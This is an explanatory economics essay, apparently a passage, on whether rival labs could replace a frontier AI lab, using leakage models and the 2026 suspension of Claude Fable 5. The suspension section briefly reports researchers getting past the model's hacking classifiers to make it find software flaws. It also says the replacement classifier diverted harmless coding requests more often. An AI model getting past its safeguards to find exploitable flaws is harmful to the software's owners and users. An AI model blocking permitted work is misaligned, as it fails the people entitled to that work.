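Open models' share has since risen well above the earlier figure of under 30 percent on two platforms. The investor Tunguz found that they accounted for 69.1 percent of tokens in a June 2026 count of named models on OpenRouter. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that their share on the gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, rose from about 11 percent in April to 62 percent on 22 August.

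*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains the narrowing gap between open and closed models as a cycle. A closed lab finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, other labs work out what it did, and the gap closes. The firm tested models from three periods, which it calls early scaling, reasoning and agentic, on benchmarks from each period. With each new period, the time open models took to match the first closed model halved. The firm judges that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

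Many buyers also seem content with models below the frontier. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from the corporate-card company Ramp, which tracks its customers' AI spending, puts the effective price of a million tokens in September 2026 at $0.68, down 41 percent from March. Frontier models such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled 45 percent of tokens, down from a peak of 53 percent in August. Cheaper models from the same two companies accounted for most of the growth, and some firms told Ramp they had made these the default for their staff. Only 6.4 percent of the businesses that spend on AI used the platforms that offer open models.

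Between 27 July and 14 August 2026, a price cut on OpenRouter served as a rough experiment. Customers could buy Terra and Luna, the middle and cheapest versions of GPT-5.6, at discounts of up to 60 and 90 percent. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, grew by about a tenth. Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points. Other labs lost 5.3 points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from other labs. In the six days after the discount ended, only about a third of the customers who had tried the two models were still using them.

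This is the opposite of what happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it suggests that customers for cheap models readily switch labs for a lower price. But the other labs' combined volume rose slightly during the discount, so their loss of share doesn't measure how many customers left. Terra and Luna were also less than three weeks old when the discount began, so some of their growth would have come without it.

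A cheap rival can hold down prices without winning many customers. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models limit what labs can charge even where those models have little market share. OpenAI cut its prices for Terra and Luna three weeks after launching them. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) attributes the cuts to more efficient systems but also notes pressure from cheaper Chinese models. In August, OpenAI also ran a temporary promotion that lowered the price of Sol by 20 percent for input and a third for output.

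### Which models and which work

Each side is right about a different part of the market. Models are close to interchangeable for routine work. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that small and mid-size models match frontier models at sorting documents, pulling out facts, answering short questions and filling in templates. A small model costs about a twenty-fifth as much. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers used less capable models for translation, on average, than for any other category of work. They paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for it, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimisation. If S sold only routine work like this, A and B could replace nearly all of it, and the leakage formula would describe the result fairly well.

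Small models fall behind on multi-step reasoning, ambiguous requests and specialist subjects. Programmers on OpenRouter chose more capable models than any other group did and moved to new ones soon after release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) divides tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In September 2026, both open and closed models could handle tasks under eight hours, but only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. Open models were about four months behind.

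Whether a customer can replace S depends on the date. Just after S has jumped ahead, customers who need the new ability cannot get it elsewhere, and many of them resemble the 12 in the example who stop buying. A few months later a rival can do the same task, probably at a lower price. By then S may have jumped ahead again, and the customers with the most demanding work will have followed it. S's sales might therefore look largely replaceable when averaged over a year, even though no rival could replace its best model while that model was new.

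The answer also depends on whether one counts tokens or money. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that open models processed 56 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026 but received only 14 percent of estimated spending. A closed token therefore cost about eight times as much as an open one on average. By volume, that market looks like a commodity market, but most of the money goes to models that buyers choose even though they cost far more than the cheapest ones. A lab that earns its revenue from expensive models is therefore harder to replace than its share of tokens suggests, though it may be easier to replace than its revenue suggests if its customers are paying out of habit, which would be consistent with Nagle and Yue's results.

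Horizontal differences make this less predictable. A company that has written its instructions and tools around one model may stay for years, even for routine work, because switching would take some weeks of rewriting and testing. After that, it would lose little by having switched. For such customers, replacement would be low in the first month and high by the end of the year.

### Leakage models for goods that differ

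A leakage modeller could accept all of this and keep the method. Climate economists have long modelled products that are not identical, such as steel or machinery. Many of their trade models use Paul Armington's 1969 assumption that buyers treat the same kind of good from different countries as imperfect substitutes. If one country taxes carbon and its steel becomes more expensive, some buyers switch to foreign steel and others pay more for the steel they prefer. The model still has a leakage rate, which depends on how easily buyers switch.

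*Asymmetric Environmental Regulation, Interfuel Substitution and Carbon Leakage* (Murray Leclair, 2024) makes a similar assumption about individual firms. In the model, each manufacturer sells its own variety of a product, and one number, ρ (rho), measures how readily buyers switch between varieties. Murray Leclair estimated the model from records of air pollution at Canadian plants. Quebec began to tax carbon in 2007 and British Columbia in 2008, while most other provinces did not. The taxes cut emissions in the two provinces by 150 million tons between 2007 and 2015, and emissions elsewhere in Canada rose by 67 million tons, a leakage rate of 45 percent.

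We can use the same description of demand for the invented labs, with S again selling 40 of 100 units and all prices equal at the start. Buyers spend a fixed total on AI, and A and B keep their prices constant. Suppose ρ is 5 and S raises its price by one percent. The average price buyers face goes up by S's share of that, 0.4 percent. A and B then sell 1.6 percent more, or 0.96 of a unit, and S sells 3.4 percent less, or 1.36 units. The leakage rate is 0.96 divided by 1.36, about 71 percent. In general, for a small change,

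L = (1 − s)(ρ − 1) / (ρ − (ρ − 1)s)

If ρ is 2, so that customers are strongly attached to their lab, the leakage rate is 38 percent. If ρ is 10, it is 84 percent, and for identical products it reaches 100 percent, because this version lets A and B expand without limit at the same cost. If AI models are less interchangeable than barrels of oil, that is a reason to expect a lower leakage rate, but not by itself a reason to stop calculating one.

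The reply works well for horizontal differences and less well for a lab that is ahead. In models of this kind, enough of one product can always make up for the loss of another. That is reasonable for translation, but a level-24 model may do in one attempt what a level-22 model can't do with any amount of output. Fixed spending is also a poor assumption for a closure. It implies that if S shut down, customers would spend the same total on A and B at the old prices, and unit sales would not fall, however much customers had preferred S. The logit handles this better because it lets people stop buying.

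Nobody yet has a good estimate of ρ for AI labs. The 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues found is for rival hosts of the same model, and Lisk's figures are for bundles of models. Economists need price changes to measure how customers move between labs, but the prices of closed models almost never changed in 2025. In an average week, prices changed for about 0.9 percent of closed-model use, compared with 10.5 percent of open-model use. OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 provided some of the variation needed for an estimate.

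## The 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 as a test of replacement

A price cut shows which customers will switch for a discount. To learn where they would go if a product disappeared, an economist would have to withdraw it from all of them at once, which no lab would agree to. In June 2026 the US government did roughly this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on Tuesday, 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards, including small AI classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign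 national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls it the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general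 access to a model.

People usually stop using a model by choice, perhaps because they found a better one or their work changed, so it is hard to tell what the model was worth to them. When Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn, all its users lost it on the same day, for a reason unrelated to how well it served them.

### What developers did without it

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub through the withdrawal. Programmers there propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and merging it makes the change part of the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line naming the model that helped, and some of these lines appear in the pull request's public description. Hua found 297 developers who had named Fable 5 at least once in the three days before the ban. She compared them with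 8,908 developers who had named Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next strongest model, but never Fable 5.

The affected developers stopped using Fable 5 within a day. It accounted for 82.3 percent of their pull requests while it was available and 0.9 percent during the suspension, when 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was clearly weaker on the usual coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects. It had solved 69.2 percent of them, compared with 80.0 percent for Fable 5.

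To find out whether the step down affected their work, Hua used difference-in-differences. If the share of pull requests merged within seven days fell by three points among Fable 5 users when they lost the model, and by two points among Opus 4.8 users over the same days, perhaps because of a holiday, the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be a drop of one point. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Hua measured the effects of losing the model and of getting it back, and averaged them.

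Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with no effect. The merge rate differed by 2.6 points, more than the estimated effect, between two periods in which nobody had Fable 5, before its release and during the suspension. Hua also looked at five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next in 2026, covering 1,208 developers. After switching, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), even though each new model had scored higher on the benchmark.

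The affected developers also kept working at about the same pace. Counting all their pull requests, whatever tool they used, they opened 4.8 a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

The merge rate is a crude measure of what they lost, though. More than 90 percent of these pull requests were merged in every period, so a better model could raise the rate only slightly. During the suspension it could have risen only about eight percentage points, and an effect at the top of Hua's interval would be about half of that. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request merged it 95 percent of the time, typically within half an hour. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied, but is weak evidence that the code was good. If Fable 5 saved its users an hour of corrections or let them attempt something harder, the merge rate would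 probably not reflect it.

Hua partly answers the first objection with the share of merges within one hour, which started at about 75 percent and so had room to rise. It did not change either, but the interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8. She explains this by saying that developers mostly give agents work the older model can already do. There is some evidence for this, since developers did not seem to give the new models different work after the upgrades. If she is right, most of these developers resemble the Lab S customers who do routine work, and few resemble the 12 who need a level-24 model.

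Hua's sample for the 74.6 percent contains only pull requests with a Claude line. It leaves out developers who moved to an OpenAI tool, so the figure isn't a diversion ratio from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Claude lines appeared on 6.7 percent of the affected developers' pull requests during the suspension, down from 16.5 percent in the three days Fable 5 was available beforehand. The share was also 6.7 percent before Fable 5 came out, which fits a return to old habits better than a move away from Anthropic. It can't rule out such a move, because developers don't always leave the line in.

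When Fable 5 came back, only 26.9 percent of the group's pull requests named it. The group may have concluded it could manage without Fable 5, but the returned product was also less attractive. Subscribers could use it for at most half of their weekly allowance, and the new classifier diverted harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8 more often. Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 5 the day before.

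### Where the traffic went

Traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter can show roughly how usage moves between labs. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blogger's tally of OpenRouter's public data, counts prompt (input) tokens over the four weeks around the ban.

| Week in June 2026 | All prompt tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 trillion | 19.1% | about 4.6 trillion | 0% |
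| 9–15 (release and ban) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 5.95 trillion | 0% |
| 16–22 (suspended) | 32 trillion | 17.7% | about 5.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| 23–29 (suspended) | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.63 trillion | 6.7% |

GLM is the model family of the Chinese lab Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The blogger concludes that the 3.1 points that Anthropic lost after its peak went mainly to GLM, and that Anthropic shrank in a growing market.

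The numbers support a milder conclusion. The fall is measured from the week of Fable 5's release, when curiosity about the new model had probably raised Anthropic's traffic. Anthropic was handling about a fifth more tokens at the end of June than in the week before the release. From the release week to the end of the month, its volume fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens while its rivals' combined volume grew by about 3.3 trillion. So even if every token Anthropic lost went to a rival, the ban would explain only about a tenth of the rivals' growth. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, lost 6.8 points of share over the four weeks without any ban on its models.

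GLM's rise from zero is also partly a result of how the models were counted, since the zero evidently refers only to the new model, GLM-5.2. In the blogger's daily figures, an older model, GLM-5.1, already accounted for about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 percent of the total. Zhipu's share therefore rose from about 2 to about 7 percent, still a large gain in two weeks.

How much the ban helped Zhipu depends partly on when GLM-5.2 came out, and the sources disagree. The blogger gives 16 June. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) puts the launch one day after Anthropic cut off access, which would be 13 June. According to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), Zhipu gave the model to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June.

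On either date, Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the ban. Its release was a coincidence, or at most timed to the ban, and a cheap new model would have won customers anyway. Willison found hosts charging $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic charging $5 for Opus 4.8. Separating the effect of the ban from the effect of the launch would take records of what individual customers did, not just weekly totals.

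OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. OpenAI received only 3 to 5 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in June, while 39.5 percent of the American businesses in Ramp's spending data paid OpenAI that month. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June, to 42.4 percent, although Fable 5 was unavailable for more than half the month. OpenAI's share barely changed. About 5.8 percent of businesses that spend on AI used platforms offering open and Chinese models, and 93.2 percent of those also paid Anthropic, so these businesses were generally adding a supplier rather than replacing one.

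Ramp counts a business as an Anthropic customer if it pays Anthropic anything, so a firm that cut its use by half would still count. Still, businesses did not leave Anthropic in large numbers. One reason may be that Fable 5 was never a large part of what Anthropic sold. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* finds that about a month after Fable 5 returned, the model made up 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp's economist attributes Fable 5's smaller share to price, since it cost about twice as much as Sol. The firms in this sample are more technical than most, so Fable 5's share among all businesses was probably even lower.

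Measured by output, replacement was almost complete. Developers proposed and merged code at the same rate, businesses kept paying, and total traffic grew. But most of the visible replacement came from Anthropic's own older model, which doesn't count as leakage. If every Fable 5 user had moved to Opus 4.8, the leakage rate from Anthropic to its rivals would have been zero, even though hardly any output would have been lost.

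### The gap at the top

The results differ for capability. The research firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several benchmarks into one index. On 16 June, Fable 5 led the index with 60 points, although it was unavailable. The best publicly available model was Opus 4.8, with 56, followed by GPT-5.5, with 55. GLM-5.2 scored 51.

The gap was wider on office-style work. Artificial Analysis rates models on such tasks by comparing their results in pairs, much as chess ratings compare players, with human performance set at 1,000. Fable 5 scored 1,818, Opus 4.8 scored 1,638 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,531. If these ratings follow the usual chess formula, judges would prefer Fable 5's result to Opus 4.8's about 74 percent of the time and to GPT-5.5's about 84 percent of the time. For 19 days, nobody offered the public a model at Fable 5's level, and Anthropic was the first lab to do so again.

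OpenAI was the lab most likely to fill the gap. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, to go only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected such severe limits.

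GPT-5.6 became available to the general public on 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 returned. Without the government's request, a close substitute might have been on general sale from 26 June, two weeks into the ban, which would have shortened the gap by five days. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies need no permission and that the testing was voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also called its own case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

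Rivals came close soon after that. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 in mid-July, one point behind Fable 5, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 57. Four weeks earlier, the best model from any other lab had been five points behind Fable 5. These labs had been working on their models since long before the ban, so the launches are evidence of how close the labs already were, but little evidence of how they respond to a competitor's setback.

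Once Sol was on sale, it did limit how Anthropic could charge for Fable 5. The company had planned to remove the model from its subscriptions and charge for it by use. On 12 July, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because they were unsure whether they would keep Fable 5. Anthropic then announced that its more expensive plans would include the model from 20 July. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) credits the change mainly to competition from Sol. During the ban, customers who wanted the strongest model had no better option than Opus 4.8.

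### One product for three weeks

The 19-day withdrawal can show how replaceable Fable 5 was, but not how replaceable Anthropic is. Anthropic lost one product in June 2026 and kept nearly everything else, including its researchers, the revenue from its other models, and its unreleased models. On 24 July it released Claude Opus 5, which solved 79.2 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, almost as many as Fable 5. A lab that had shut down would have released nothing, and the longer it stayed closed, the more such models would be missing.

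If Anthropic had vanished, Opus 4.8 would have gone too, and Fable 5's users would have had to switch to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is only one point lower on the index, so it might have been good enough for routine work. It is less clear that OpenAI could have served them all. Willison reports that Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was worried about computing capacity, and OpenAI would have had far more reason to worry if it had taken on all of Anthropic's customers in one week.

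The ban also came only three days after Fable 5 went on sale, when almost nobody had built anything around it. Its users returned to what they had been using the week before, so the episode resembles a delayed launch as much as the loss of a supplier. They also had reason to expect it back, since Anthropic told them on the day of the ban that it believed there had been a misunderstanding and was working to restore access. A company that expects its supplier back within weeks will probably not rewrite its software for another one.

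The oil studies found that replacement grows over the years as competitors build new capacity, and rivals had no time to build any in 19 days. The only sign of a longer-run response came from investors. Zhipu's share price rose after the ban, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Shen that investors had immediately seen the opportunity. If Fable 5 had remained unavailable for a year, investors' money might have paid for a stronger competitor.

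The hardest thing to correct for is that the government was intervening at several labs at once. When a lab withdraws a model by choice, its rivals are free to respond. In June, OpenAI, the closest rival, was holding back its own best model at the government's request, and the labs still free to release what they liked were mostly Chinese and further behind. This probably made replacement at the top look slower than it would be after a voluntary pause, though only by days if OpenAI would otherwise have launched on 26 June.

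A government ban also gives customers a reason to leave that a voluntary pause would not. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They advise smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in reserve. A customer who follows that advice is protecting itself against the US government, so it would have the same reason to leave OpenAI or Google as to leave Anthropic.

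## Chips serve one lab at a time, ideas serve all

If all of Anthropic's customers had moved to OpenAI in June 2026, OpenAI would have needed much more computing capacity, and the obvious place to find it would have been the data centres Anthropic no longer needed. The leakage formula leaves this out because it assumes that rivals respond only to price. A lab that shuts down frees chips, buildings and engineers, but it also stops producing ideas that its rivals may already have been using.

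Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls a good rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at once. A chip is rival and a training method is non-rival. Economists call a good excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, whether or not it is rival. A training method is non-rival but excludable while a lab keeps it secret.

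Romer's example of a non-rival good is the design of a disk drive, which might take a firm 10,000 hours of engineering time. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another hundred workers, but not a second design. Training a frontier model similarly produces a file of parameters, and a lab that wants to serve twice as many customers needs roughly twice the chips but no second training run. Romer also points out that a firm selling its disk drives for what each one costs to make would never earn back the cost of the design, so firms pay for research only if they can keep the results to themselves to some extent. S's ideas therefore can't all be free to its rivals, or S would have had trouble paying for them.

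People's skills are rival, because a person can't be in two places at once and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

### What S leaves to its rivals

Suppose chip makers can't raise production this year and every lab wants more chips than it can get. If S stops buying, the makers sell its share to the next customers in line and produce as many chips as before. These customers replace 100 percent of S's chip use.

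The climate equivalent is the leakage that occurs when a country burns less fuel. Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, show that this leakage is complete if producers can't change their output, and zero if they can supply any amount at a constant price. For chips, their formula comes to

L = (1 − s)d / ((1 − s)d + ψ)

where s is S's share of chip purchases, d is the other buyers' demand elasticity without its minus sign, and ψ (psi) is the supply elasticity. If S buys 40 percent of the chips and d is 1 (both invented), the leakage rate is 100 percent when ψ is 0, 86 percent when ψ is 0.1, and 38 percent when ψ is 1.

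In the oil studies leakage grew over the years, but with chips it can fall. When S stops buying chips, leakage is highest at first, while supply is fixed, and then falls if the makers respond to weaker demand by building fewer factories. If they still have a long backlog of orders, they will probably build just as many.

Anthropic's plan to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions was one sign that computing power was short in 2026, though a company might also ration an expensive model to protect its profits.

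China's chip shortage is partly due to US law. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the rules. So if S is American, its unused chips could legally go to an American rival but not to a Chinese one. Chips also aren't perfectly interchangeable between buyers. When the US government began to require licences for the H20, another chip Nvidia made for China, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory. That would hardly have happened if other customers had been waiting to buy the chips at the same price.

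There are other reasons why 100 percent replacement of chips may not mean 100 percent replacement of S. Some of the chips might go to banks, film studios or weather services. On the other hand, a rival that took over one of S's data centres would also get the memory, cooling and grid connection, and could start much sooner than if it had to build its own.

What happens to S's staff depends on why S closes. In Romer's growth model, the stock of human capital determines how fast the economy grows, so a researcher who moves from S to A goes on contributing. If S runs out of money, most of its engineers will probably make that move. If S closes because its staff think the work is too dangerous, some of them may leave the field for good, and its rivals will have to train other people.

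### How ideas get from one lab to another

Research papers are the oldest way for ideas to spread between labs. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. A more recent example is vLLM, free software for running language models. Kwon and colleagues report that it can serve two to four times as much text as earlier systems on the same hardware, without making users wait longer. A lab that adopts it gets the equivalent of extra chips without taking any from other labs.

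Engineers also carry what they know to their next employer. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, came from OpenAI. An engineer's labor is a rival good because she can work for only one lab at a time, but what she learned at her old lab is non-rival because that lab still has it after she leaves.

A product can also help rivals by showing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI published impressive test results and a general description of the model, but it withheld the details of its training and hid its raw reasoning from users. Other labs still learned that the approach was worth funding, and they could divide their researchers among fewer alternatives.

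Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, made by training existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on text that R1 generated. A competitor can do the same with another lab's model by buying access and saving the answers, although labs usually forbid this in their terms of service.

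With open weights, rivals can build on the original model. Jin and colleagues compared official open models with versions that other developers had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the official release, with the largest gains among small models. They also counted how often developers copied, or "forked", GitHub projects related to language models around major US policy changes. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The timing fits the idea that a country short of chips will rely more on shared software, but other things were happening in Chinese AI in the same weeks, so the comparison shows only an association. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also moved toward methods that save computing power, which suggests that a shortage of a rival good, such as chips, can encourage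 people to work on non-rival ones, such as ideas.

If S shuts down, others still have its papers and open weights, and everyone still knows what its products could do, but distillation from its closed models stops at once. So A and B lose little in the first weeks and may even gain by hiring S's former engineers. Their loss grows with time as they miss the discoveries S would have made.

### How quickly rivals catch up

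DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI first released o1. That gap is within the range Nagle and Yue found for open models in 2025, and SemiAnalysis's tests suggest such gaps have been shrinking.

These times between products don't show how much the second lab learned from the first. GPT-5.6, which nearly matched Fable 5, went to its first customers only 17 days after Fable 5 came out. OpenAI couldn't have copied Fable 5 in that time, so it must have got there mostly through its own work or ideas already in circulation. A short gap can mean either that copying is easy or that nobody needed to copy.

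### When rivals lose more than they gain

Suppose S cuts its output by 10 units and also cuts its research. At the 55 percent leakage rate from the earlier example, A and B add 5.5 units because the price has risen. But suppose they also lose 7 units because they learn less from S. Their combined output then falls by 1.5 units, so the leakage rate is −1.5 divided by 10, or −15 percent. Total output falls by 11.5 units, more than S's own cut.

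This is harder to achieve than it looks. When A and B become less efficient, the price rises further, and that brings back some of their output. To find the full effect, let k be the number of units that the rivals lose, at the old price, for each unit S cuts. The market is then short of 1 + k units. Rivals make up a share L₀ of any shortage, where L₀ is the ordinary leakage rate, so their total change is L₀(1 + k) − k, which gives

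L = L₀ − k(1 − L₀)

| Units rivals lose at the old price when S cuts 10 | Rivals' output after the price adjusts | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | 55% |
| 5 | +3.3 | 33% |
| 12.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 15.6 | −1.5 | −15% |

For the missing ideas to leave the rivals 7 units lower, the rivals would have to lose about 15.6 units at the old price, a quarter of what they sell. S cut its own output by a quarter, so its rivals would have to depend on its ideas about as heavily as S does.

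If total chip supply is fixed and A and B take over all of S's chips when S shuts, the number of chips producing AI output stays the same, but output per chip can fall because A and B have to do without S's ideas. If it falls by 10 percent, total output drops from 100 units to 90. A and B then sell 90 units instead of 60, replacing 30 of S's 40, or 75 percent. The leakage rate reaches zero only if output per chip is 40 percent lower than it would have been with S.

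A 40 percent difference could arise quickly, because efficiency has improved very fast. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. At that pace, a lab that gets its improvements two months late is about 40 percent less efficient than it would otherwise be. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the fall came partly from better chips, which don't depend on S. But it suggests that even a fairly short delay in ideas could matter as much as all of S's chips.

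### Climate models in which clean technology spreads

Climate economists have worked on the same problem for more than twenty years. Golombek and Hoel, in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* (2004), argued that the standard account of leakage assumes fixed technology in every country. If a country's climate policy leads to cheaper ways of cutting emissions and these reach other countries, emissions there might fall too. They identified cases where this happens but didn't claim it was the usual result. Greaker, Golombek and Hoel, in *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries* (2018), later explained that such models all require one country's research to lower other countries' costs. They mention a Norwegian aluminium company that received 1.6 billion kroner in public money to develop a cleaner smelting process, but planned to keep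 the process secret instead of patenting it, for fear that other firms would copy it. That money may cut emissions in Norway, but it can't do much for smelters elsewhere.

Gerlagh and Kuik used a model of the world economy to simulate the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, in 2010. Without spillovers, leakage to developing countries was 13.8 percent if the United States and Australia took part and 16.8 percent if they didn't. The researchers then assumed that part of firms' move away from fossil fuels came from new energy-saving technology, and that this technology spread freely between countries. Leakage became negative once new technology accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the move. Technical change that did not spread made no difference to leakage. Their later article, *Spill or leak?* (2014), also finds that moderate spillovers are enough to make leakage negative.

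Their result depends on how much fuel supply responds to price. In a simplified version of the model, the share of new technology has to exceed 28 percent if the supply elasticity is 2, and an impossible 556 percent if it is 0.1. When producers pump the same amount at almost any price, someone will burn it, however efficient everybody becomes. Likewise, all of a fixed supply of chips will be in use whether or not S exists. But a barrel of oil releases about the same carbon dioxide whoever burns it, while a chip's output depends on what its user knows, so leakage of AI output can be negative even when leakage of chips is 100 percent.

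A country that cuts emissions usually does more research, and other countries cut theirs too because they learn from it. Rivals of a lab that shuts also slow down, but because they lose the research it would have done. The closer equivalent to the climate case would be a lab that stops building stronger models and has its researchers develop safeguards that other labs can adopt cheaply.

Leakage also depends on how much countries cut. *A Good Opening* (Bosetti and De Cian, 2011) modelled a coalition of the rich OECD countries with 2050 targets of 20 to 50 percent below their 2005 emissions. With mild targets, the coalition mostly saved energy and developed little new technology for others to use. With strict ones, it developed plenty but also pushed fuel prices so low that other countries stayed with fossil fuels. Leakage was zero or negative only for cuts of about 30 to 35 percent. It became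 positive when the model used a discount rate of 3 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, because fuel prices fall before the new technology arrives.

How much leakage a lab causes by cutting back depends on what it cuts. If S sells less but keeps doing and publishing research, its rivals gain customers and lose no ideas, so leakage stays around its usual 55 percent. If S stops its research but keeps selling its existing model, its rivals gain few customers and eventually go without the ideas S would have published. A lab that wanted to slow the frontier could choose the second option, though its model would soon be out of date.

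### Gaining knowledge from a competitor and losing customers to it

All these models assume that spillovers exist and then calculate the consequences. Spillovers are hard to measure because a competitor's research both gives a firm ideas and takes some of its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects by noting that firms can share either technology or customers without sharing both. They found that the knowledge effect was larger, and that the return to research for society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. Smaller firms benefited others less because they tended to work in technical niches.

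Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the work to 2015 with 1,985 US companies. They sorted each company's patents into 426 technical classes and its sales into industries. Two companies whose patents fall into the same classes in the same proportions get a technology score of 1, and two with no classes in common get 0. For each company, they added up everyone else's research, weighted by this score, and did the same with a score based on sales. This let them examine how a company fares when its technical neighbours do more research and when its competitors do.

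Companies tended to have higher market value and productivity when their technical neighbours did more research, and lower market value and fewer patents when their competitors did. The researchers estimated that an extra dollar of research returned 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the company. Companies also spent a larger share of their sales on research when their technical neighbours or competitors did more of it. This fits poorly with the claim that rivals fill the gap, because if AI labs behave like these companies, A and B would cut back their research after S closed.

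That assumption is doubtful. The sample covers public companies in many industries, and the method needs companies that overlap in technology or customers but not both. AI labs are unusual in overlapping almost completely in both. Labs also keep many of their best methods secret, so patents would be a poor guide to how close their technologies are.

When a field becomes promising, every company in it does more research and becomes more valuable, even if none of them learns from the others. To get around this problem, Lucking and colleagues ran a check using only changes in research spending caused by changes in tax credits, which have nothing to do with how promising a field is. The link between neighbours' research and market value fell by two thirds, though the estimated effect on productivity stayed about the same. AI has been a promising field, so when labs improve together, some of the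 apparent spillover probably reflects that promise rather than labs learning from each other.

### Would rivals have found it anyway?

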